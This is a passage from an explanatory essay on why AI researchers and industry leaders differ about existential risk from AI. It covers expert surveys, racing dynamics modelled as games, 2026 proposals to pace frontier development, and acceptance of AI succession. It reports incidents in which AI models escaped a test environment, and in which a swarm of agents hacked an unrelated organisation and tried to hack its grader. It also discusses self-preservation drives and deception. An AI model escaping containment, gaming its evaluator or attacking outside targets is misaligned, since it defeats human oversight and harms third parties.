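Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, suspects the latter. He declined to take the AI Impacts survey after reading its questions. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he objects that many of them come from an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". In particular, not every researcher accepts that machines will outdo people at everything. Someone who thought such machines had only a 20% chance of ever existing, and a 5% chance of causing extinction if they did, would put that risk at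 1%, but their answer to the main question would be 5%.

This doesn't seem to have inflated the results much. Grace and colleagues also gave separate groups of respondents three more direct questions about AI causing human extinction or permanent disempowerment, and the published wording doesn't tell people to assume that such machines will exist. Between 41% and 51% of respondents put the risk above 10%, so the numbers were no lower without the assumption.

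Dietterich also doubts that most respondents analyzed the risks carefully, and the survey results support him. Researchers asked about tasks gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do all of them by 2047, while those asked about occupations gave the same chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a set of tasks, so a gap of 69 years suggests that many people were guessing. The survey also had one question about extinction from AI in general and another about extinction only because humans could not control AI. The narrower danger can't be more probable, yet 51% put it above 10%, compared with 47% for the broader one. Chance could explain a difference that small, but a careful group should have given the broader danger the higher figure.

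Other critics questioned who took part. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the leading conferences on AI ethics, and suspected that junior researchers were more likely to reply. AI Impacts has also taken money from effective altruists, whose movement tries to do the most good with limited resources and often treats AI as an existential threat. Grace replied that at least one survey should ask researchers about extinction, though not only about extinction.

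The UCL team has preferences too, and wants policymakers to concentrate on harms that already concern the public rather than speculate about future ones. A question that lets respondents name only one worry helps that case, because it hides any others they have. Neither survey can establish how seriously researchers take the risk of extinction, but together they make it hard to argue either that most dismiss it or that most put it first.

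### Surveys since 2025

Both surveys are now out of date. When UCL closed its survey in July 2024, no AI company had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test and hacked another organisation. Forecasts also date quickly. In April and May 2026, a panel of AI experts gave a median forecast that, by the end of the year, AI would be able to complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model reached 3 hours and 6 minutes before the panel's survey had closed.

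AI Impacts does not seem to have published the results of its 2024 survey. Grace said in July 2025 that they should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk's (2025) question, *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?*

In the most recent survey of researchers, held between 1 and 9 October 2026, about a month after Jacob Coxon's resignation, the news site Cybernews questioned 103 people who had worked on AI papers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), nearly 40% wanted companies to slow the development of the most advanced systems. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, apparently describing the same survey, reports that more than half wanted to slow or stop it. In the AI Impacts survey three years earlier, 35% said slower progress would make them most optimistic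 about humanity's future. The comparison is only weak evidence that opinion has shifted, because the two surveys worded their questions differently and, with so few respondents, chance alone could move the Cybernews figures by about ten points.

Most of the Cybernews respondents still thought the main dangers were how people might use AI and its effects on society, and about half expected AI to be good for humanity in the long run. But 30% found it very plausible that a self-improving AI would pose a major risk to humanity within five years, and another 33% found it somewhat plausible.

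Two larger studies asked experts from other fields as well as AI researchers. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) used the Delphi method, in which people give anonymous estimates, read one another's reasons and revise their answers. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) describes another round of the panel that forecast the software tasks. The panel includes AI scientists, economists and policy researchers.

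| Study | Fieldwork | People | Bad outcome | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grace and colleagues | October 2023 | 2,778 AI researchers | Extremely bad in the long run, such as human extinction | Median 5% |
| Saeri and colleagues | Late 2025 | 272 experts | More than a million deaths, over $100 billion in losses, or comparable harm to society within five years | Over 10% for 18 of 24 risks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | May–June 2026 | Mixed expert panel | AI kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if it is rapid |
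| Cybernews | October 2026 | 103 AI researchers | Self-improving AI poses a major risk to humanity within five years | 30% very plausible |

The second row isn't necessarily much more alarming than the first, because it concerns a loss of $100 billion, which is tiny compared with extinction and could result from a fraud epidemic. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) also describes the panel as experts on AI risk, who presumably worry about it more than most computer scientists do. The third row is more informative, because the same experts gave very different answers depending on how fast they assumed AI would improve. Much of the apparent difference in concern may therefore come from different forecasts of AI progress.

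### Tools, agents and unfamiliar terms

Specialisation could explain why somebody who builds AI has not thought much about extinction. Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who expects catastrophe, points out that most researchers know one branch of AI, such as computer vision, and compares them to software developers, who aren't necessarily experts on security.

Field (2025) tested how much this matters by surveying 111 experts, about two-thirds of them academics, for *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*. He drew on interviews from 2022 in which Vael Gates presented the standard arguments for existential risk to around 100 AI experts and asked what they thought. Field used an AI model to identify the main objections in 42 of these interviews, then turned the nine most common into statements, some worded to express the worried view and others the sceptical view. The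 last three columns show average agreement with each statement on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Statement | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may deserve moral concern | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce advanced AI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without goals of their own | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
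| People generally overstate catastrophic risks | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off an AI that behaves badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop drives for self-preservation and control | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

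The experts' answers tended to reflect one of two outlooks. Some experts saw AI as a controllable tool. They tended to think that future systems would have no goals of their own, that an off switch would be enough, and that people were exaggerating the danger. They also wanted advanced AI sooner. Other experts saw AI as an uncontrollable agent that would try to preserve itself, and they wanted more caution.

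People in the two groups could still agree that catastrophe deserves attention. Since 77% said researchers should be concerned and 43% thought the risks were overstated, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can consistently hold both views, just as a doctor can take a disease seriously and think the newspapers exaggerate it.

Field also asked the experts about technical terms, and 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had only heard the name. The term refers to a step in Tegmark's argument, that AIs with almost any goal would tend to protect themselves and gather resources. The figure was 58% for scalable oversight, which means ways of supervising AI systems more capable than people. Among those who knew scalable oversight well or fairly well, 15% agreed that we can always turn AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

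This is some of the best evidence for complacency among researchers. An expert who relies on an off switch without knowing the main argument for why an AI might resist being switched off is like Farida, who relies on regulators she has never looked up. Field suggests that some scepticism comes more from not knowing the research than from disagreeing with it.

His data only partly support that. Familiarity with instrumental convergence had a correlation of −0.23 with the belief that people overstate the risks, so it accounts for only about 5% of the variation in that belief. Field recruited most of his safety researchers through a fellowship in AI safety. They knew the vocabulary and were worried, so they could have produced much of the correlation despite being only about 9% of the sample. Worry could also lead to familiarity, because people who are already worried about AI have more reason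 to read about it. The most concerned experts also knew slightly less about standard machine learning, so each side could accuse the other of ignorance.

An experiment within the survey tested the ignorance explanation more directly. Each participant rated the nine statements before and after reading one of four passages. Three were warnings by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, the computer scientist Bill Joy and the former OpenAI employee Leopold Aschenbrenner. The fourth was a magazine article about preventing malicious use of AI, which mentioned neither advanced AI nor extinction.

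Few participants changed their views after the reading. There was a slight shift towards concern, but Field found no statistically significant effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, or about 22 for each passage, so he could easily have missed a small effect. Five minutes of reading is also a poor substitute for learning a field. Still, some participants explained why they were unconvinced. One understood the argument but rejected it, complaining that the passage extrapolated naively from a graph and comparing this with expecting transistors to shrink forever.

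### Who answers for what AI does

Researchers who worry mostly about misuse may see the danger as somebody else's responsibility. O'Donovan and colleagues see some evidence of a "division of moral labour", in which researchers are responsible for the quality of their work and everybody else is responsible for how people use it. A chemist who develops a fertiliser might likewise not feel responsible for bombs made from it. A researcher who thinks this way can worry sincerely about AI without seeing any reason to change their own work. Karanam adds that respondents who named misuse rarely specified who would misuse AI or how.

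The theory fits less well with another UCL result. Two-thirds of respondents agreed that the people who create AI systems should be responsible for those systems' real-world impacts. Some may have been thinking of companies rather than themselves, but a majority at least rejected the idea that makers can pass all the blame to users.

The division also matters more for some risks than for others. If a criminal uses AI to write fraudulent emails, there is a user to blame, but no rule about users would prevent a superintelligence from pursuing a goal its developers set badly, because that failure happens during development. Researchers who habitually look for danger among users could miss that kind of failure without being indifferent to it.

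Careers might also matter. A doctoral student in computer vision earns a degree and a job by publishing on computer vision, and a paper on controlling superintelligence may count for little with the people who award them. Jeff Clune has said that admitting worry was once almost dangerous for a career. Peter Slattery, one of the researchers behind the Delphi study, told the University of Queensland that AI companies have limited incentives to slow down or invest enough in safety. None of this shows how much career incentives shape what individual researchers believe.

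Karanam reports that about the same share of company staff and academics named extinction, which counts against a crude version of the theory that researchers play it down because their employers profit from AI. Company staff were, however, more likely to say that the public worries too much about AI's risks, and almost none named environmental harm. Their employers' interests may have influenced only some of their answers, or people with those opinions may be more willing to join a company.

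Interviews by Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), reported in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, fit the crude theory even less well. They spoke to 25 researchers in August and September 2025, mostly from leading AI companies and universities. Company researchers had a more direct financial stake in AI, but they were less sceptical of explosive growth than academics were. A cynic could reply that it suits a company to have staff who think its product will change the world. Of the 25, 20 named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks. That share can't be generalised to all AI researchers, because the interviewers had invited 182 people and chosen many of them for their work on the subject.

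### The case for working on something else

Researchers may give the risks of advanced AI low priority because they think it is too early to work on them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023) collect many such arguments in *AI Risk Skepticism*, though they aim to refute them and classify each by the mistake they think it makes. The computer scientist Michael Littman, for example, thinks it is fine to raise awareness of the dangers, but he compares designing specific safeguards before anyone understands advanced AI to engineering airbags before anyone has thought of cars. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy reply that safety research may take longer than building the AI, so waiting for a clearer target is like buying a fire extinguisher once the house is burning.

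Many researchers in the AI Impacts survey seem to have taken a position close to Littman's. Grace and colleagues described Russell's worry that an advanced AI will give people exactly what they ask for instead of what they want, and 54% of respondents called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on than other AI problems at the time. But 70% of those asked wanted society to prioritize safety research more, so they were not hostile to other people doing it.

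The argument that advanced AI is too far away to worry about has weakened. In Field's survey, 42% agreed with it. In the Cybernews survey of October 2026, 22% thought advanced AI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. Littman's airbag comparison fits less well now that many researchers think advanced AI is already here. But 52% of the Cybernews respondents thought that reaching advanced AI would take a fundamental breakthrough, so some researchers can still reasonably say that it is too early to design safeguards.

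Other sceptics expect advanced AI but think people can control it. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) sets out the case Yann LeCun made on the Lex Fridman podcast. He expects capabilities to arrive gradually, which leaves time to correct mistakes. He also expects people's own AI assistants to block AIs that try to manipulate them, as a spam filter blocks junk mail, and breakthroughs to spread through the industry too quickly for anyone to keep a decisive lead for long. Yampolskiy, on the same podcast, likened permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. He argued that such control would require the most complex software ever written to run without a single bug for a century or more, and that a fatal error would leave no second chance.

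The two men agree that extinction would be bad, but disagree about how quickly AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures. Koçak and colleagues used several AI models to break down the arguments of the podcast's guests and find the first point where opposing arguments differed. On existential risk, about 40% of these initial disagreements were about causes and effects, 26% were about forecasts, and only 11% were about values. If sceptics simply cared less, we would expect more of the disagreements to be about values. But podcast guests have usually thought about the subject, so these results can't rule out complacency among researchers who aren't interviewed.

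Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the most developed case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity. They distinguish between inventing an AI method, building products with it, and getting organisations to use those products. The last step is slow. A hospital, for example, has to retrain its staff, rewrite its procedures and satisfy regulators before it can rely on a new system, and factories took decades to reorganise around electric motors. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore expect society to have time to adapt, and think people can keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what an AI has permission to do. They would rather make society resilient to many kinds of failure than restrict who can build AI, because they fear such restrictions would concentrate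 power.

Someone who accepts this case has good reason to work on fraud, bias or unreliable medical software, and needn't be complacent. O'Donovan and colleagues go further and suggest that AI researchers in general tend to see AI as a normal technology, but their survey doesn't quite establish that. A researcher whose main worry is misuse could still expect a superintelligence that criminals or governments will misuse, and half of the respondents thought advanced AI was inevitable.

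The normal-technology argument is weakest where AI could become dangerous without spreading through society. In the interviews by Field and colleagues, 17 of the 25 researchers expected companies or governments to increasingly keep the AI systems best at coding or research for their own use. Others thought companies would have to release such systems because they need the revenue. If companies do keep them, one could use AI to build better AI in its own data centres, and slow adoption by hospitals would do little to slow it. A researcher could therefore agree with Narayanan and Kapoor that hospitals will adopt AI slowly and still fear what happens inside an AI company.

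## Why do people who fear AI keep building it, or give up on slowing it?

Some AI company leaders fear advanced AI more than most of the researchers in those surveys do. Dario Amodei has put the chance of things going very badly at 25%, while the median researcher in the AI Impacts survey put the chance of an extremely bad outcome at 5%. Yet Amodei runs Anthropic, which trains some of the world's most capable models and raised $81.3 billion by going public in November 2026, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026). If he means what he says, he can't be building AI out of indifference.

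Some safety advocates also fear AI but do little to slow it because they think nobody can. Like the people who fear AI but keep building it, they rely on the belief that its development is inevitable. About half of the researchers in UCL's survey also hold this belief.

### Four reasons to keep building

The simplest reason is that they expect someone else to build it if they don't. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The two went on to found OpenAI together, and the email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against the company.

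It is roughly true that if one company stopped building advanced AI, another would soon reach the same point. The leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, as Amodei says in The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’*. But a delay could still be worth having. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, estimates that even an extra year or two for alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. The argument also ignores the companies' combined effect. If five companies each keep building because the others would, none makes much difference alone, but AI advances quickly only because they all continue.

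Others think someone will inevitably win the race to build advanced AI, and that it should be them. In July 2025 Mark Zuckerberg promised everyone a personal superintelligence from Meta, and contrasted this with rivals who wanted to automate all valuable work and leave humanity on a dole. PC Gamer's *Artificial superintelligence is 'now in sight' according to Mark Zuckerberg* read this as a warning not to trust anyone else's superintelligence. Amodei worries more about governments, and writes that not building AI may put it in the hands of authoritarian powers. Rivals can make the same argument. According to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*, a DeepSeek engineer rejected calls to slow down because he didn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable.

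Even a developer that really is more careful can do harm by joining the race. Suppose a careless company would have a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it built superintelligence first, and a careful company would have a 10% chance. If the careful company joins and has an even chance of winning, the overall risk falls from 20% to 15%. But if the extra competition makes both companies hurry and adds six percentage points to each one's risk, the overall risk becomes 21%, so the careful company should have stayed out.

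Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, accepts that being ahead accelerates the field, but he defends a "Race to the Top", in which a leading company adopts safer practices and its competitors copy them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices won them over, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic draws others into racing towards superintelligence as well as towards safety, and that it could set a good example from second place. Nobody has measured either effect, so we don't know whether the six points in the example should be one or ten.

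A third reason is that safety researchers need to study the most capable models. OpenAI's charter says the company must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. Amodei similarly thinks that a pause in 2023 would have made little sense. In his view, the models of the time could not deceive people or act coherently in the world, so studying them would have taught researchers little about the dangers of advanced AI.

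This is a good reason to build a model that researchers can learn from, but not to build its successor straight away. The next model will always be more like superintelligence than the current one, so a company that kept following this argument would never stop building. Amodei now calls current models an almost endless gold mine of insight, and concludes that this is the time to slow down. Researchers can also study a frontier model without working for a company that competes to build one, if such a company gives them access.

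Finally, some insiders believe that nobody can stop AI. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* (2023) said the company didn't think it "possible or desirable" for society to stop developing advanced AI forever. In November 2026, Amodei still called stopping or pausing "infeasible and undesirable". Whether a halt is feasible and whether it is desirable are separate questions, but people who think a halt is undesirable have little reason to look hard for a way to achieve one.

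A permanent halt is also much harder to achieve than a delay of a few years. Training a frontier model takes an enormous number of specialised chips, which are easier to detect than a small hidden laboratory. Researchers have drafted the full text of an international agreement to delay superintelligence until people can build it safely. They concede that the agreement would give up the American lead and that inspections might leak secrets. These are serious obstacles to a halt, but they don't make it impossible.

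### A game with two developers

All four arguments depend partly on what other developers will do, and a simple game shows how much that can matter. Two developers each decide whether to pause or race without knowing the other's choice. The numbers are invented and represent how good each result is for the developer making the choice, including its chance of surviving.

| | The other pauses | The other races |
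|---|---|---|
| Pause | 4 | 1 |
| Race | 3 | 2 |

If both pause, they have time to make AI safe and neither falls behind. If only one races, it wins the market but may lose control of a system it built in a hurry, so its payoff is 3 rather than 4. The one that paused does worst, because it loses its business and still faces the danger.

Let *p* be the probability that the other developer pauses. Pausing is then worth 4*p* + 1(1 − *p*), or 1 + 3*p*, on average. Racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + *p*. Pausing is better only when *p* is above 50%.

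The belief that AI is inevitable can be self-fulfilling. If two developers each think the other has a 30% chance of pausing, both race, and each sees the other racing and concludes that it was right to race. If they had started at 70%, both would have paused and been just as sure they were right. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

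Now suppose a lone racer gets 5 instead of 3, perhaps because the winner takes the whole market or the developer thinks the danger is small. Racing is then worth 5*p* + 2(1 − *p*), or 2 + 3*p*, which is 1 more than pausing whatever *p* is.

| Chance that the other pauses | Pause | Race, if a lone racer gets 3 | Race, if a lone racer gets 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.9 | 2.3 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
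| 70% | 3.1 | 2.7 | 4.1 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma. Both developers race and get a payoff of 2, though each would get 4 if both paused. Persuading them that AI isn't inevitable wouldn't stop them, because each would race even if it knew the other would pause. A penalty on racing would stop them if it reduced a racer's payoff by more than 1.

The two kinds of developer can also compete with each other. If one gets 3 for racing alone and the other gets 5, the second will race whatever the first does. The first would rather have paused, but once it understands that its rival will race, it will too. A single developer that thinks the danger is small can therefore keep one that fears it in the race.

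Even in the stag hunt, more rivals make a pause less likely. If a developer has four rivals, a pause might work only if all of them join. If each rival independently has an 80% chance of pausing, the chance that all four will pause is only 41%. In that case, pausing is worthwhile for the developer only if each rival is at least 84% likely to pause.

Promises alone don't solve the problem. In both games, a developer that intends to race benefits if the other pauses, so it has a reason to promise falsely that it will pause too. The economist Robert Aumann made this point in 1990 about a game with the same structure as the stag hunt. A developer that wants others to believe its promise therefore needs to give them a way to check it.

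### Nine hours in September

OpenAI was the first of the big companies to slow down in 2026. It paused frontier training in August after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment, according to Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September, days after Jacob Coxon's resignation, Altman told staff he was open to a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, adds that the company was short of computing power and had stopped accepting new customers for its $200 subscription.

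Amodei published his first essay on pacing on 12 September. He had two reasons for changing his mind about how fast AI should be developed. AI had been improving much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors (recursive self-improvement). The attack on Hugging Face also alarmed him. In that attack, a swarm of OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the system grading them. He feared that a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

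His plan had three steps. AI companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with the same access as employees, companies in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and governments would then try to reach an agreement with authoritarian countries. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Outside evaluators can report whether a company is doing what it promised, and the game's developers have no one in that role.

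An hour later, Musk wrote "Dario is right." Altman agreed at 12.30, and that evening Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the direction was correct but the details needed work (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, the proposal was a bid for rules that would keep out competitors.

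Musk's support was weaker than it first appeared. Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that he thought research was unlikely to slow, but that companies could withhold new capabilities from the public. Withholding them would do little about recursive self-improvement, which happens inside the companies. Altman went further on 14 September, saying that companies shouldn't wait for legislation or an exemption from competition law. He said OpenAI now writes a "safety case", an explicit argument that a training run is safe, before runs that it expects to make a model much more capable. But according to The Free Press Journal's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, he stressed that pacing did not mean stopping.

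NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts at least 10 to 12 launches or updates by the big American companies in September, and 16 models from Chinese companies. This is weak evidence that nobody slowed down, since the count includes minor variants and companies must have trained some of the models before Amodei wrote his essay. But the governments' reactions were clear. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and that China's Global Times called the plan an attempt to hold back Chinese AI.

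The White House accord that followed on 29 September was only 308 words long. David Robinson, who had recently resigned as a leader on OpenAI's safety team, said in KSL's *In Silicon Valley, AI founders cheer Trump's calls* that the accord was no substitute for law, and that new generations of models were arriving within weeks of one another.

### Fourteen days, or ninety

On 22 November, Alexandr Wang of Meta said it was lazy thinking to assume that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is how to build it safely. The next day he added that "this path is not inevitable", according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He thought a good future would probably require the whole industry to leave its "default path".

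Wang didn't say whether Meta was on that path. TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence* quotes him saying that Meta had delayed its Muse model for months over safety, and that Zuckerberg wanted every company to use most of its computing power for customers rather than for self-improving AI. Common Dreams reports that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, broadly agreed with Wang's essay but noticed that Wang never promised in it that Meta would slow down or stop. In the stag hunt, a developer in Wang's position could raise others' confidence by committing to a pause they could verify, which is a much bigger step than telling them they have a choice.

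On 30 November, Amodei asked Congress to stop companies from using a new model to develop its successor for 60 to 90 days. Anthropic itself would wait 14 days as an experiment. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the company might lengthen the wait over time. Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks. UA.News reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, though smaller-scale research continued.

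The philosopher and mathematician Olle Häggström thought this was pitiful. He had compared Amodei's original plan to slowing from 90 km/h to 50 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the only sensible thing was to stop. After reading about the 14 days, he changed the 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026).

How much the wait slows progress depends on how often companies finish new models. If a company finished one every eight weeks, a 14-day wait would lengthen each cycle by at most a quarter, while a 60-day wait could roughly double it. The actual effect would be smaller, because researchers could still use the previous model during the wait.

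Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, published their own proposal a few hours after Amodei's. They want limits on how far superintelligence can exceed people, and would let developers pass each threshold only after showing that their safeguards were good enough. They argue that even perfectly aligned AI might be beyond human control if it far exceeds human understanding. That weakens the case for "better us than a rival", since careful developers might not be able to control such an AI either.

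VandeHei and Allen's *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. The column, reprinted in Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), also points out that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there were still no new laws and no real enforcement.

### Which game are they playing?

OpenAI's account of its own choices resembles the stag hunt. According to The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*, the company would rather forgo superintelligence than let people lose control of their future. It complains that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards. It also says that it paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, which put it at a real competitive disadvantage. If OpenAI is sincere, it would prefer a joint pause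 to winning alone, and better information about its rivals could change what it does.

Amodei wants the law to impose a far longer wait on everyone than the 14 days Anthropic has accepted for itself. That difference could fit either a prisoner's dilemma or a stag hunt, because a developer in a stag hunt would also avoid a longer wait if it thought its rivals were likely to race. His remark that only a law can ensure universal compliance fits both games too, because a law can reassure developers who want to pause as well as punish those who don't.

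The embedded evaluators could eventually help tell the games apart. Suppose they confirmed that every rival was keeping to a 60-day wait, and one company still cut its own wait short. That company would be racing because it benefited from doing so even when its rivals waited, rather than because it expected them to race.

Anyone who believes, as Trump does, that whoever wins AI wins would most like to race while others pause, and so would anyone who thinks catastrophe unlikely. The evidence from 2026 therefore suggests a mixture of the two games. Several American company leaders talk as if they were in a stag hunt, while the White House acts as if it were in a prisoner's dilemma, and Chinese developers may be in either. The DeepSeek engineer might keep racing because he distrusts the American companies, even if he would prefer a joint pause.

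Pausing is also less all-or-nothing than it is in the games. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down by as much as their lead over China without falling behind. Within that margin, a country that pauses alone would do better than the 1 in the table implies. But the United States' lead doesn't protect any one American company, and Anthropic could lose its place to OpenAI in much less time than China would need to catch up.

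### Who profits from inevitability?

The belief that AI can't be stopped is convenient for people who sell AI. A company that convinces politicians of this has less regulation to fear, and one that convinces investors can raise money more easily. The belief can also reassure employees, who may feel less responsible for something they believe would have happened without them. Fithian complained that the industry sets the terms of public debate, and that slowing down properly would mean taking power away from the industry's leaders.

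This is a good reason to check the claim, but it doesn't show the claim is false. Critics also accuse AI companies of profiting from the opposite message. Sacks argues that the rules Amodei wants would impose fixed costs that big companies can absorb and small ones can't. Alberto says others read the first essay as marketing before Anthropic's share sale. Anthropic's shares rose more than 10% on the day Amodei asked for the government to have the power to halt AI development, though they were also recovering from a slide the week before.

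If critics can explain both "nobody can stop us" and "please stop us" as greed, then accusing a company of greed doesn't help us judge which statement is true. OpenAI's training pause and Anthropic's six-week delay are more informative than any of the essays because both involve giving something up. But the delay is a much smaller sacrifice than the pause Fithian wants, which would immediately stop the training of new frontier models while governments negotiate.

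### Giving up in the safety movement

Resignation is easier to understand in people who have warned about AI for decades. On 1 April 2022, Eliezer Yudkowsky announced on the discussion site LessWrong that his institute, MIRI, had a new strategy called "Death with Dignity". He wrote that humanity would not solve alignment or even try very hard, so people should help it die with slightly more dignity.

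Yudkowsky measured dignity in points, one for each doubling of humanity's odds of survival. Someone who raised the odds from 1 in 1,000 to 2 in 1,000 would earn the same point as someone who raised them from even to two to one. Even a person with almost no hope therefore has a reason to keep working. By this measure, Yudkowsky was trying to prevent resignation, though readers could easily take the title to mean the opposite.

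The date left readers unsure how seriously to take the post, and Yudkowsky played on that doubt in the text. Many took it as his real view, and some found it demoralising. Jeffrey Ladish, who also worked on AI risk, replied within days that people should "play to your outs" instead. In card games, an out is a card that could still save a losing player, and playing to your outs means playing as if that card will come. Ladish and Yudkowsky recommended much the same work, but Ladish worried that talk of dying well would make people stop looking for ways to survive. Yudkowsky didn't withdraw for good. He later co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and MIRI now campaigns for a halt.

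In her December 2022 essay "Let's think about slowing down AI", Katja Grace of AI Impacts observed that people who thought AI might kill everyone seldom considered trying to slow it down, and often dismissed the idea as hopeless before examining it. She pointed to technologies that people had held back despite their value, including human cloning, geoengineering and some genetic engineering. She also questioned whether AI development was an arms race, since racing to build AI makes little sense if it would kill whoever builds it first.

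Grace's examples show that restraint is possible, but they are only a partial guide to AI. Human cloning never offered a company billions in revenue or a government a military advantage. Nuclear weapons did offer a military advantage, and several countries built them. Still, Grace needed only to show that slowing AI deserved serious thought, and one clear case of restraint refutes the idea that people always build whatever they can.

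By 2026, the movement's leaders were worried but mostly not resigned. In February, 59 people invited to a summit on existential risk gave a median probability of 25% that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose power before 2100. The mean was 34%, and individual answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median estimate implies a 75% chance of avoiding such a catastrophe, so there is still plenty to work for.

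Fifty-eight of them chose up to three fields that most needed significantly more resources. The most common choices were advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the United States, while only 15% chose technical safety research. People who thought politics couldn't affect the outcome would be unlikely to favor these fields. However, one participant sounded like Piotr, expecting competition to produce superintelligence and seeing no way for humans to control it.

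We can't infer from these answers how common resignation is in the wider movement, because the organisers had invited people who were already leaders in the field, and anyone who had given up would have been less likely to come. The survey also had no separate category for slowing or pausing AI. One participant wanted to add it and give it much more support. They conceded that a pause would be hard to achieve, but argued that every plan for continuing at full speed looked fragile.

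## Why would anyone accept being replaced by AI?

Some people who build AI expect it to take over and don't mind. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) describes a researcher from a major AI company who cheerfully said, after a New York symposium in September 2025, that it would be okay if no humans survived. He reasoned that AI learns from human writing, so the human spirit would in some sense live on. The AI company employee quoted in Teslo's *Handing over humanity* (2026) also expected superintelligence to rule, but he called this "not my preferred outcome", only better than everybody dying. He is resigned, like Piotr, whereas the researcher in New York is accepting, like Lars, the retired biologist who doesn't mind if machines come after us.

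Journalists use the term "AI successionists" for people who want AI to replace humanity. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres calls the term misleading because many others in Silicon Valley want humans to turn themselves into a new species, for example by copying their minds into computers. Torres argues that ordinary humans would die out then too, since their successors would have no use for them. But that is a prediction, and people who want humans and the new species to live side by side have not accepted replacement.

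### Children of our minds

The oldest argument for acceptance is that AIs will be our descendants. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, set it out in *Mind Children* (1988) and later books. It runs roughly as follows:

1. People inherit culture as well as genes, and since the invention of printing culture has changed far faster than genes have.
2. Machines will eventually be able to carry that culture forward without us.
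3. They will learn our skills and share our goals and values, so they will be our children in the way that matters.
4. Parents want their children to outdo them, so we should welcome machines that surpass us.

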